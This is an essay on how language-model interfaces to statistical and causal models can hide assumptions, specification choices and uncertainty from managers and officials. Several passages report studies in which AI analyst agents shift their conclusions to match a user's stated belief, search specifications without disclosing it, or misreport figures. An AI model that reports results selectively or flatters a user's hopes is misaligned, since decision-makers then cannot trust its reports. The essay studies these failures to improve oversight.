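# Plain-language interfaces to statistical and causal models, and what they hide from decision-makers

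## Models, their assumptions and plain-language interfaces

A plain-language interface is software, now usually a language model, that takes questions about a model or a dataset in ordinary language and answers in prose. Lenders, clinicians and budget officers rely on statistical models for decisions about loans, treatments and spending, and many of them need help reading the models' output. Analysts used to give that help, but language models increasingly do. The underlying model is the one whose results the interface reports. It is separate from the language model that writes the answer, and may be a regression with eight coefficients, while the language model has billions of parameters. Some hospital software already includes a plain-language interface. *Healthcare Intelligence*, a product page from the American medical-records company Epic, describes an embedded assistant that builds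 reports from users' plain-language questions.

### A question about phone calls

Suppose a hospital manager asks such an assistant whether phone calls after discharge reduce readmissions. The hospital has two years of records, including which patients a nurse reached by phone. The assistant replies in one paragraph that patients who took a call in their first days at home came back within a month noticeably less often than those who did not. It adds that the difference is too large to be chance and that the hospital can expect fewer readmissions if it extends the calls to every ward. The manager now has to decide whether to hire nurses.

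The paragraph is based on a statistical model, a mathematical description of how quantities in data vary together, with unknown numbers that software estimates from the records. Here the model might give each patient's probability of readmission from age, diagnosis, length of stay and whether the patient took a call. A causal model also specifies what would happen to readmissions if somebody changed only the calls. This cannot be determined from the records alone, because they contain each patient's outcome either with a call or without one, but not both.

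The manager's question therefore has at least two readings, and they differ in their estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis aims to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods paper for social scientists, asks researchers to state that quantity in terms that exist outside any statistical model. For the phone calls the candidates are:

- an association: P(return | took a call) − P(return | took no call)
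- a causal effect: P(return if every patient gets a call) − P(return if no patient does)

The assistant computed the association, perhaps with some adjustment, but its closing sentence about extending the calls was about the effect. An analyst can try to get from the association to the effect by comparing called and uncalled patients who were alike in everything recorded before the call, then averaging those comparisons over all patients. As *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* (2023) explains, such a quantity equals the causal effect only if certain assumptions are true. An assumption is a condition that must hold for a result to mean what people take it to mean, and the result itself does not show whether it holds.

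The assumption most likely to fail here is that the records contain every important common cause of taking a call and staying out of hospital. When it fails, the result is confounding, in which a common cause makes the supposed cause and the outcome vary together even if the first has no effect on the second. Patients in better health, or with someone at home, probably answer the phone more often and also return to hospital less often. The called group would then do better even if the calls had no effect. Confounding may also have affected studies of early physician visits after discharge. *Associations Between Early Physician Follow-up and Post-discharge Outcomes* found fewer readmissions with early visits across all the pooled studies but no significant difference in the randomised trials.

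Randomisation removes this problem because chance decides who gets a call. Yiadom, Domenico and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a Follow-up Telephone Call Program on 30-Day Readmissions (FUTR-30)*, randomised 3,054 patients at one hospital. In the group with the call programme, 14.9% returned as inpatients within 30 days, against 15.3% with usual care, a difference of −0.4 percentage points with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 2.1. The data are reasonably compatible with calls that prevent almost three readmissions per hundred patients and with calls that add two. This uncertainty interval reflects sampling error if the model's assumptions hold. Those assumptions matter to the manager because an interval around the figure from the hospital's own records would also reflect sampling error, but confounding could shift the whole interval without widening it.

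Other studies also found no clear effect on readmissions. *Effectiveness of Synchronous Postdischarge Contacts on Health Care Use and Patient Satisfaction* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled seven randomised trials with 7,075 patients and found a risk difference of 0.00, with an interval of two percentage points either way. Du, Anada and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, compared 7,091 patients in British Columbia. Staff assigned them to calls or usual care by a partly random procedure that depended on how many nurses were free each day. Readmissions within 30 days were 6.6% and 6.7%. So the assistant's confident "yes" is probably wrong, or at best describes an effect too small for these studies to detect.

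The Canadian study also shows how much a result depends on the estimand. After adjustment, visits to emergency departments did fall by about 12% over 30 days, although the meta-analysis found no such reduction across its trials. Only 1,752 of the 3,911 patients in the call group completed a call, so the study estimated the effect of putting patients on a call list, which a manager controls, rather than the effect of a conversation with a nurse. The study excluded patients from psychiatric units, so applying its results there would be extrapolation, the use of a model for cases unlike those on which analysts fitted it. The assistant's phrase "every ward" involves the same kind of extrapolation, unless the hospital's records already cover every ward.

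### Three kinds of interface

The manager's assistant is an agent. It takes a question and a dataset, chooses and runs an analysis, and reports the result in prose. It has to choose the data, variables, controls, model and test. One complete set of these choices is a specification, and a single choice with two or more defensible options is a fork. In *Democratizing statistics*, Enríquez, Levine and Nguyen (2025) imagine a nurse who analyses patient outcomes this way without waiting for an analyst. The agent builds the model only after it receives the question, so nobody can have validated the model beforehand. The estimand, which is the quantity that people want to learn, may also never be stated in words. *Reorganizing Graduate Statistical Inference for Modern Biostatistical Practice* (2026) warns about this in the teaching of human statisticians, where the estimand can stay implicit when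 analysis starts from a model.

A narrator only turns the output of a fixed model, usually one prediction with some supporting numbers, into prose. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, built one for forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The forecasts were based on the previous seven weeks' consumption, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each received the forecast, the inputs, the model's accuracy figures and a breakdown of the forecast by input, and wrote at most six bullet points and 200 words. The paper tested whether the texts helped by comparing the same two language models' accuracy with and without the text on tasks such as estimating the size of the forecast's error. No people took part. Because somebody else has already chosen the model's specification, a narrator cannot pick a bad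 one, but it does select which of the numbers reach the reader.

A conversational explainer answers a series of questions about a fixed model, computing each answer on demand. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and unusually transparent design. A language model translates the user's question into a short command built from operations such as "filter", "change" and "predict". A separate engine runs the command on the underlying model, and templates turn the results into sentences. In a sample conversation about diabetes, a user asks for the model's predictions for patients over 30, and then for its predictions if their body mass index rose by 10. The system replies that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of these patients, and for 69.9% after the change.

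Both figures correctly describe the model's output, but they are not forecasts of what would happen to patients who gained weight. For patients who are already heavy, the raised value may lie outside the range of the data. The system can also translate a question into the wrong command. When Slack and colleagues compared the commands with hand-checked ones, their best language model, a fine-tuned T5, matched exactly on 64% of questions about a credit dataset, 66% about criminal reoffending and 77% about diabetes. This is a strict measure, since a differently written command can give the same answer. But when the command is wrong, the user gets a correct answer to a different question from the one they asked, phrased as clearly as any other reply. TalkToModel's templates partly guard against this by repeating the filter in the reply ("On data with age greater than 30.0"), so an attentive user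 can spot a mismatch.

The kinds of interface overlap in practice. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues had GPT-4 both summarise a model of pneumonia deaths and answer questions about it.

### How feature attribution works

Narrators and explainers often work from a feature attribution, a division of one prediction into contributions from each input. The most common method is SHAP, which borrows its rule for dividing from cooperative game theory. As Lukassen and colleagues set it out, the contributions satisfy

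prediction = base value + sum of the contributions,

where the base value is roughly the model's average prediction, before it has any information about the case in hand.

Take an invented patient and a model with three inputs. The base value is a 15% risk of readmission. The patient had several admissions last year, had a long stay this time, and took the follow-up call. Suppose that with only the earlier admissions known the prediction would be 21%, with only the long stay known 17%, and with both known 27%. The credit due to each input then depends on the order in which one reveals them. If the admissions come first they add 6 points and the stay adds another 6; if the stay comes first it adds 2 and the admissions add 10. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives the admissions 8 points and the stay 4. Let the call take off 3 points whatever the order. Then

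24% = 15% + 8 + 4 − 3.

A narrator might turn this into "The patient's risk is 24%, mainly because of earlier admissions, and the follow-up call lowered it." The first half fairly describes the arithmetic. The second half doesn't answer the manager's question, though it seems to, since the model may have assigned those 3 points because patients who answer the phone tend to be healthier. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's own documentation, cautions against using attributions to decide what to change in order to alter an outcome.

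An example from Lengerich and colleagues shows how easily a plain-language answer can get the sum wrong. Their pneumonia model adds up contributions in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 found the contribution for that age, 0.29, converted it into a probability and reported a 57.2% chance of dying. Lengerich and colleagues call the answer correct. The conversion is correct, but GPT-4 treated one contribution as the whole prediction, leaving out the base value and every other input. If the base value were −2 (an invented figure, equivalent to a 12% risk) and the other contributions cancelled out, the prediction would be −1.71, or about 15%. GPT-4 printed its formula and added that a patient's actual risk could differ because of other factors, but neither would have alerted a reader who did not already know that a base value was missing.

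### A table, a dashboard and a paragraph

Before such interfaces the manager would have received a regression table or a dashboard. Each format puts different things in front of a reader.

| Format | What it displays | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Regression table | An estimate, an interval and a p-value for each variable, and so the list of variables | Causes that nobody recorded; how patients came into each group; whether a new case resembles the old ones |
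| Dashboard | Current counts and trends, with filters by ward or month | Intervals; adjustment for differences between groups |
| Paragraph | A conclusion, often with one number and a reason | Whatever the writer did not select |

Du and colleagues' table for emergency visits within 30 days has seven rows. The row for the call programme has a rate ratio of 0.878, an interval from 0.783 to 0.983 and a p-value of .02, meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in fifty if the programme did nothing. The other rows are age, sex, a readmission-risk score, length of stay, day of discharge and hospital location. A trained reader can see that some factors, such as living alone, have no row. Such a gap matters little in a study that assigns patients partly at random, but it could account for the whole result in the manager's records, and a table would at least make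 it visible.

The same table has serious limits for a manager because it gives rate ratios rather than numbers of patients. *A Causal Roadmap for Generating High-Quality Real-World Evidence* also objects to the habit of treating a regression coefficient as the target of an analysis, even when the regression is correct. The study behind the table reports a more useful figure for readmissions elsewhere. About 625 patients were on the call list for each readmission prevented, with an interval that includes no benefit.

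Dashboards require users to know what to look for. In the dashboard that Slack and colleagues used as a comparison, users who wanted the most important inputs for one patient had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs.

A paragraph could in principle contain everything in the table, but in practice a person or a program has condensed it. The text of Du and colleagues' article states that age had no significant association with emergency visits, while their 30-day table gives age a p-value below .001. The error is small and has no bearing on the calls, but readers can catch it only because the article includes the table. Ambiguity is harder to catch. GPT-4 wrote of the pneumonia model that predicted risk rose with albumin, a blood protein, "up to about 2.1". Lengerich and colleagues point out that the sentence could describe three different features of the graph, one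 of them an artefact of missing values.

### The case for plain language

None of this makes the table the better choice for most managers. A reader who cannot interpret a rate ratio gains nothing from seeing it, and may well skip to the row with the smallest p-value. Lukassen and colleagues, who are critical of narrators, grant that the intended readers of attributions typically lack the statistical literacy needed to interpret them. Slack and colleagues started from evidence that even practitioners struggle to choose an explanation method and interpret the result. The healthcare workers in their study answered questions about a model more accurately through conversation than with the dashboard.

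Plain language can also state warnings that readers of a table would need training to infer. When Lengerich and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to look for abnormal patterns, it reported that the pneumonia model contained impossible negative albumin levels. It also reported that predicted risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, normally a bad sign, and suggested that scarce data or more aggressive treatment of those patients might be the reason. Few managers would have seen these problems in a graph. Enríquez and colleagues hope for assistants that do this routinely, and they found that ChatGPT 4o would carry out some checks of statistical assumptions when prompted to. But they also note that novices, who would benefit most from the extra checks, may not recognise that they matter. The main question is therefore whether an interface conveys assumptions when the reader has not asked about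 them.

### Oversight, from question to decision

Oversight here means being able to notice when a result should not be relied on, and to act on that. To notice, a person needs a cue in what they see and enough knowledge to recognise it. To act, they need time and authority, for example to call in an analyst, or to start the calls on half the wards and compare them with the rest. A manager who signs the assistant's recommendation is not exercising oversight if the assistant's paragraph gave them no way to tell a sound result from a confounded one.

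Two terms from research on automation describe how oversight fails. Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. A manager without automation bias can still over-rely on a system by checking everything on the screen when the problem is in something the screen doesn't show.

In the hospital's case, people and software handle the result in several steps. The manager's question becomes one of the many analyses the records allow. The estimate and its interval become a sentence. If the manager asks about a particular patient, an explanation accompanies the prediction, whether or not the model's training data included similar patients. A difference between groups becomes advice to extend the calls. The manager then judges from the wording how far to trust the advice, perhaps asks a follow-up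 question or looks at the data, and decides whether to hire the nurses.

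## How a plain question becomes one analysis among many

To answer the hospital manager, the assistant has to turn "Do phone calls reduce readmissions?" into a calculation, and the question leaves most of that calculation open. A "call" could mean that a nurse dialled or that the patient picked up. A "readmission" could be any return within 30 days, only an unplanned one, or any return within 90 days. If there are also four reasonable sets of controls, two ways to treat patients who died in the meantime, and two suitable models, these five choices produce 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 96 specifications. The assistant may try several, but its paragraph reports one, and a reader cannot tell from it that the other 95 exist.

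### From words to a computation

Some of the choices concern what everyday words mean. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o that answers questions by writing database queries. It wrote working queries for 236 questions about finance, staffing and road collisions. They read each query and judged that 153 of them, or 65%, computed something other than what the question asked. When asked for the intersections with the highest fatality rate, the agent ranked them by total deaths, which favours busy ones. It also treated accounts with a single negative balance as having "recurring overdraft cycles".

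GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these plain mistakes. But some of the 153 are not clearly mistakes. In 28% of them, the agent turned a comparative word such as "severe" or "unusually large" into a fixed cut-off, for example withdrawals above 10,000. Mahmud and Kandogan would prefer a cut-off two standard deviations above the average, but that is one of several reasonable rules. The agent makes a choice for the reader when it sets a cut-off for "unusual", whereas confusing a total with a rate is an error that anyone who reads the query can correct.

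The agent also has to choose what to predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models, GPT-6 Astra among them, to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In all three settings, earlier decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. If a hospital gives its frailest patients extra care, for instance, its records will show them doing fairly well, and a model trained on those records will rate similar patients as low-risk. The difference is between two estimands:

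- E[Y | X], the expected outcome for a person with characteristics X, given whatever staff decided in the past
- E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for the same person without the intervention

The decisions called for E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention for people with characteristics X. Under the study's assumptions, code could estimate it by training a predictive model only on people who had not received the intervention. When the prompt gave no hint, the six language models tested in August 2026 never handled this problem in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models handled it in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. A language model scored the responses, and one of the researchers checked its labels by hand.

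In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models wrote that past decisions had affected the outcomes but produced code that didn't account for this. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses were correct. For the newer models, a plain description of the intervention and the purpose of the predictions was nearly always enough. A manager could provide that description, but would need to know that it matters.

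Putting an expert between the agent and the manager may help less than hoped. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which researchers gave agents arbitrary preferences about outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting. Expert analysts working with the agents followed those preferences in 86% of choices.

### Dollars or shares

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, measured how much agents' results differ when they make such choices independently. They gave 150 agents the same trade and quote data from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 100 of the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 ran the other 50. Each agent tested six hypotheses about whether some feature of the market had changed. For each hypothesis, it had to propose a measure, estimate the average change per year and test whether that change differed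 from zero.

One of the six was trading volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Every agent's estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Both answers are correct, because dollar volume is the number of shares times their price, and a price rise of about 11% a year reconciles the two figures.

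The choice between dollars and shares explained about 95% of the variance in the estimates. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, was 10.69 percentage points a year across all the agents, but only 0.11 to 0.25 among agents that had made the same choice. Because 60 of the 150 agents chose shares, the lower quartile fell among their estimates and the upper quartile among those of the agents that chose dollars, so the overall interquartile range is almost exactly the gap between the two groups.

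A reader would not have learned any of this from an uncertainty interval. The interval around 6.1% reflects sampling error if volume means dollars, and both it and the interval around −4.6% exclude zero.

Volume is the most clear-cut of the six cases:

| Feature of the market | Interquartile range, points a year | Most influential fork | Share of variance it explains | Range once that fork is fixed |
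|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11–0.25 |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Logarithm or raw value | 88% | 0.003–0.11 |
| Price impact of trades | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% | 1.35–2.59, leaving out one group of six agents |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithm or raw value | 21% | 0.005–0.12 |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% | 1.45–2.73 |
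| Realised spread (what traders pay after prices adjust) | 5.28 | Weighting of trades | 14% | 1.26–3.26 |

A reader could resolve nearly all of the disagreement about volume by asking whether it was measured in dollars or shares, but no single question would do that for the realised spread. For market efficiency, some of the analytic choices are too technical for most readers to ask about. Among agents that used autocorrelation, a measure of how well past price changes predict the next ones, the typical estimate went from +1.6% to −0.6% a year depending on whether they took absolute values or kept the signs.

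A user who checks an answer by asking the same question several times can be misled, because a model may make the same analytical choice each time. Gao and Xiao also ran the task with 35 agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. Someone using those models would have read repeatedly that volume had fallen, and could easily have mistaken the agreement for robustness. Choices also differed between the two Claude models: 87% of the Sonnet agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used a different measure.

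Review by other agents did not resolve the disagreement either. Two AI reviewers commented on each report, and 42% of the agents then changed a measure, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. After the agents next saw the five best-rated reports, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, since the agents had no analytical reason to switch.

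### What the user hopes to find

Nobody in that experiment wanted volume to have risen, but managers and officials often hope for a particular answer, and it can show in how they ask. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) tested how much this matters in 4,946 runs with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The datasets covered red cards in soccer, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and American election surveys. The study fixed the estimand in advance so that agents could not disagree merely by measuring different things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also audited the full transcript of every run and passed 67% of the runs.

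Each agent also received one of five personas, ranging from a sceptic who suspected the hypothesis was false to an analyst told to search for whatever specification best supported it, without disclosing the search. Between these two personas, the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming trial. Random assignment in the programming trial removed confounding, but it evidently still left choices in the analysis that could change the conclusion.

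Most of that shift required an explicit instruction to search. Prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference. The auditor also rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive persona and 23% of those with the neutral one. These rejections narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found larger effects from belief alone. Its agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, studied four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent received a prompt with one of two opposing beliefs and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. It then ran ten rounds of ten specifications each and chose one of the hundred as its finding.

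On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, or 2 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, those with opposing views on immigration differed by 0.028, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large. A gap of 0.008 remained after Miao and colleagues broke any real link between immigration and welfare attitudes by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years.

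In the logs, agents prompted with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. The gap grew over the ten rounds as they tried different analyses, and grew again when each chose its final specification. At one point two agents got essentially the same negative estimate. The agent with the anti-immigration prompt accepted it as a finding. The agent with the pro-immigration prompt treated it as possibly confounded by differences between countries and added controls for them. Either response would be reasonable if an analyst applied it regardless of the result.

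These findings are easier to reconcile with those of Bertran and colleagues than they first appear. Miao and colleagues instructed the agent to recall its perspective at the start of every round and to pick one result out of a hundred. Bertran and colleagues' mildly worded prompts did neither. A single hopeful question is probably close to those mild prompts, while a long session in which the user keeps asking for another look until the answer seems right is closer to Miao and colleagues' ten rounds.

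### What a finished report leaves out

Most of the opposing analyses passed review. GPT-5.4 judged 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%) free of major methodological flaws after another agent had repaired statistical errors. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed a sample of 40 without knowing that agents had produced them, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31 (78%). The human reviewers did not agree especially well. Pass rates for opposing beliefs did not differ significantly, so poor analysis on one side cannot explain the gap.

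Both groups of reviewers worked from a structured summary of the chosen specification, with about as much detail as a published article gives. A reviewer can tell from such a summary whether an analysis is defensible, but not whether the agent ran it first or picked it from a hundred, which greatly affects how far the result can be trusted. If an effect does not exist, 100 independent tests of it have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one result with p < .05. Specifications run on the same data are not independent, so the real chance is lower, but nobody can estimate it without knowing how many the agent tried. The auditor that Bertran and colleagues used could often detect such searching because it had the whole transcript.

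Reports also omit many of the choices behind the analysis they present. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a tool that uses Claude models to extract analytic decisions from code and compare them with the accompanying text. They applied it to 204 of Bertran and colleagues' soccer analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 by human teams. From the text alone, the tool recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' reports and 53% of those in the human teams' reports. About 7–9% of decisions appeared only in the code, though this figure roughly doubled in one comparison when a different Claude model did the reading.

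The tool mapped 317 forks across the 223 analyses. Most matter little, because they come up in few analyses or because nearly all the analyses take the same option. To find the forks where the analyses split, Balaji and colleagues calculated an effective number of options, 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …), where each s is the share of analyses that took one option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.2. Only 17 forks had a value above 1.5 and came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. The fork most strongly associated with an agent's conclusion about referee bias was the method for estimating standard errors, which few readers of a summary would think to question.

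A manager receives far less than these reviewers did, often a single paragraph. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) makes a similar comparison for questions that involve no data, such as whether one should fear death: the answer depends on one set of choices about framing and assumptions, out of many possible sets, and the reader never sees those choices.

### Human analysts disagree too

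The manager's former analyst also ran one analysis and reported one result. When 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds). In a later study of immigration and social policy, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect, and the choices that the organisers could identify explained less than 3% of the variation. In another study, 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses on shared data. Results varied between teams by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

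Language models make the problem much cheaper to measure, though they did not create it. The finance study took about 27 person-years of work. Gao and Xiao's experiment, which was modelled on it, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Agents can also keep a complete log of what they tried, which human analysts rarely do.

The reply is a good one for research, but easy measurement helps someone who asks a question and receives a paragraph only if somebody does the measuring. Agents could also make disagreement harder to notice. Twenty hospitals with twenty analysts would probably analyze the data in different ways and eventually find that their results conflicted. If all twenty used the same model, they might nearly all make the same choice at a step that determines the answer, as 34 of the 35 Codex agents did when they measured volume in shares, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

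Agents may also overlook methods that people would choose. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend line by ordinary regression, while 58% of the human teams used relative changes from one period to the next. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this difference.

### Mapping the other paths

Multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification, or a large sample of them, and reports how the result varies. Miao and colleagues built a multiverse for the immigration question by pooling the specifications their agents had tried, including those from agents with no stated belief. After AI review, 4,392 specifications remained, and 71% of them gave a negative effect. The central 95% of the estimates covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average uncertainty interval from a single analysis. The results depended most on how immigration was measured. Specifications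 that used the number of foreign-born residents tended to give negative effects, while those that used the number of recent arrivals tended to give positive ones.

Miao and colleagues also propose a statistic, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is within such a collection. For a reported result t,

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t).

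Suppose the hospital's assistant reported that calls prevent four readmissions per hundred patients, but only 10 of 1,000 defensible specifications gave a reduction that large. The m-value would be 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. It reflects how the result would vary across specifications with the same data, whereas a p-value reflects how it would vary across new data with the same specification. A highly significant result can still have a very low m-value. For example, one human team's estimate on immigration was more than twelve standard errors from zero but had an m-value of 0.03.

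If researchers reported typical specifications, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05. The share was 13.5% among the human teams' results and 40% among their statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also mean that people explore more widely than agents do. About a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never generated, and such results could land in the tails even if nobody selected them.

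A low m-value does not show that a result is wrong, either. If the hospital's records lack any measure of how healthy patients were on discharge, almost every specification will have the same confounding, which makes calls appear to help. An estimate close to the randomised trials' finding of little or no effect would then fall in the tail and have a low m-value, even though it is the most accurate. The spread of a multiverse shows only how much the result depends on the choices that vary within it, so it cannot reveal an error that all the specifications share.

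### Who decides which specifications count

Gao and Xiao then built a multiverse for each of ten published papers from a management journal. One agent listed the options for each analytic decision, and another judged whether each option was valid. The judging agent also fixed how p-values would be calculated before anyone had seen an estimate. Other agents then ran the analyses and checked the code. These agents used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and analyzing a typical paper cost $56.

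A published conclusion survived in a specification if the effect had the same sign and p was below 0.05. In two papers, the conclusion survived in none of the valid specifications. The highest survival rate was 78%, for one of the two outcomes in another paper. Signs held up much better than significance. In one paper, all 216 specifications gave the same direction, but the typical effect was half the published size once the agents removed controls they had judged invalid. The papers often did not discuss the choices that mattered most. Five papers contained an explicit assurance about robustness that their data did not support. The ten papers were not a random sample, so these numbers do not give a failure rate for published research.

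All these percentages depend on which specifications the judging agent admitted. It rated 952 of 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the exercise, it agreed on 66% of the options that could be matched and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. It found no survival for the outcome that had 78% in the first run, because it judged that the policy had affected too few units for any p-value to be informative. On another paper, survival rose from 10% to 46% because GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed controlling for pre-existing trends, as the first run had done throughout. GPT-6 Astra, which judged only the validity of options on four papers, was stricter and twice declined to endorse any method for the main p-values.

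Someone has to decide which specifications to include, and they can include too many or too few. Including weak specifications adds meaningless spread, and a multiverse can become what Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, in a critique that Balaji and colleagues take up, call an analytic "black hole". Excluding too many brings back the original problem, except that the analyst now chooses a set of specifications instead of one. A list of forks drawn up in advance can also omit important ones. Of the most frequent decision points in the soccer analyses, 60% were missing from the list that Bertran and colleagues had used. Balaji and colleagues therefore chart the forks from the code and leave people to judge the options. Their viewer hides the direction in which each option would push the result, so that nobody can judge an option by whether they like its effect.

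The ten papers stated claims that an agent could use to judge each option, but a plain question often doesn't include one. Whether "trading volume" should mean dollars or shares depends on what the person asking will do with the answer. A broker who charges per share needs the number of shares, while one who charges a percentage of the value needs the dollar amount. No statistical rule can settle this, but the person asking could do so quickly if the interface let them choose.

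## How ranges and qualifications are lost when results become sentences

Whichever specification an assistant chooses, it then has to put the results into words. Suppose a budget officer asks whether a job-training programme will pay for itself. The analysis estimates a net saving of $2 million, with a 95% interval from a loss of $1 million to a saving of $5 million. The assistant replies that the programme "is expected to save $2 million". The sentence is accurate, but the officer cannot tell from it that the programme might lose money.

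The interval is enough to work out roughly how likely a loss is. A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that distance is $3 million, so one standard error is 3 / 1.96, or about $1.53 million. With a normal distribution of that spread centred on the estimate,

P(loss) = Φ((0 − 2) / 1.53) = Φ(−1.31) ≈ 0.10,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. So there is about one chance in ten of a loss and, by the same method, about one in four of saving less than $1 million. (This use of the interval assumes that the officer had no earlier reason to expect one figure rather than another. If similar programmes have mostly lost money, the chance of a loss is higher.) Had the interval run from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, a loss would have been practically impossible, and the assistant could have written the same sentence.

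### Three kinds of doubt

The one-in-ten chance of a loss reflects only sampling error. An equally defensible specification might use a different comparison group and estimate a loss of $0.5 million, with an equally wide interval. The chance of a loss would then be 63%. An officer who gave the two analyses equal weight would put the chance of a loss at about 36%.

The language model can also misreport what the analysis found, for example by copying a figure from the wrong row of the output or describing a gross saving as a net one.

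| Doubt about | In the example | A typical hedge | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The true saving may differ from $2 million because the data are limited | "It could be somewhat higher or lower" | More data |
| The specification | Another comparison group gives a loss | "Results may depend on modelling choices" | Running the alternatives, or a reason to prefer one |
| The language model's own statement | $2 million may not be the figure in the output | "I may have misread the results" | Comparing the sentence with the output |

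A hedge about one of these gives no information about the others. Even if the assistant has copied the $2 million correctly, the chance of a loss is one in ten. A warning that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower doesn't reveal that a different comparison group turns the saving into a loss. The word "probably" in "the programme will probably save about $2 million" could refer to any of the three.

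*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct uncertainty, about a number given the evidence, from indirect uncertainty, about the evidence behind it. Direct uncertainty usually appears as a range and indirect uncertainty as a list of caveats. Doubt about how a statistical model was specified is mostly indirect, but a language model's uncertainty about its own sentence fits neither category.

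Even carefully defined terms may cover only one kind of doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, attaches terms such as "very likely" to its findings. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that these terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some statistical method. On that reading, "very likely" does not cover doubt about the method.

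Some users do notice what a number leaves out. Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, looked at feedback from 44 users of a public fertility calculator, 37 of them patients. The tool gives results such as a 35.04% chance of a first baby after one cycle of treatment. Patients most often asked whether the prediction applied to them, given a characteristic missing from the form. The model did omit smoking and body mass index. But these patients knew what was on the form because they had filled it in, whereas someone reading a result in a paragraph often doesn't know what information it was based on.

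### What readers take "likely" to mean

An assistant that does mention the risk of a loss may well describe it in words rather than numbers, and readers interpret such words very differently. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from an IPCC report, and asked what probability the authors had in mind. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw only the words in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%.

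Giving some of these readers one-click access to the IPCC's table of definitions helped only a little. Printing the range beside the word in each sentence worked better. The share of interpretations outside the official definition fell from 53% to 41%, and the median interpretation of "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which is still well above the range the IPCC intended.

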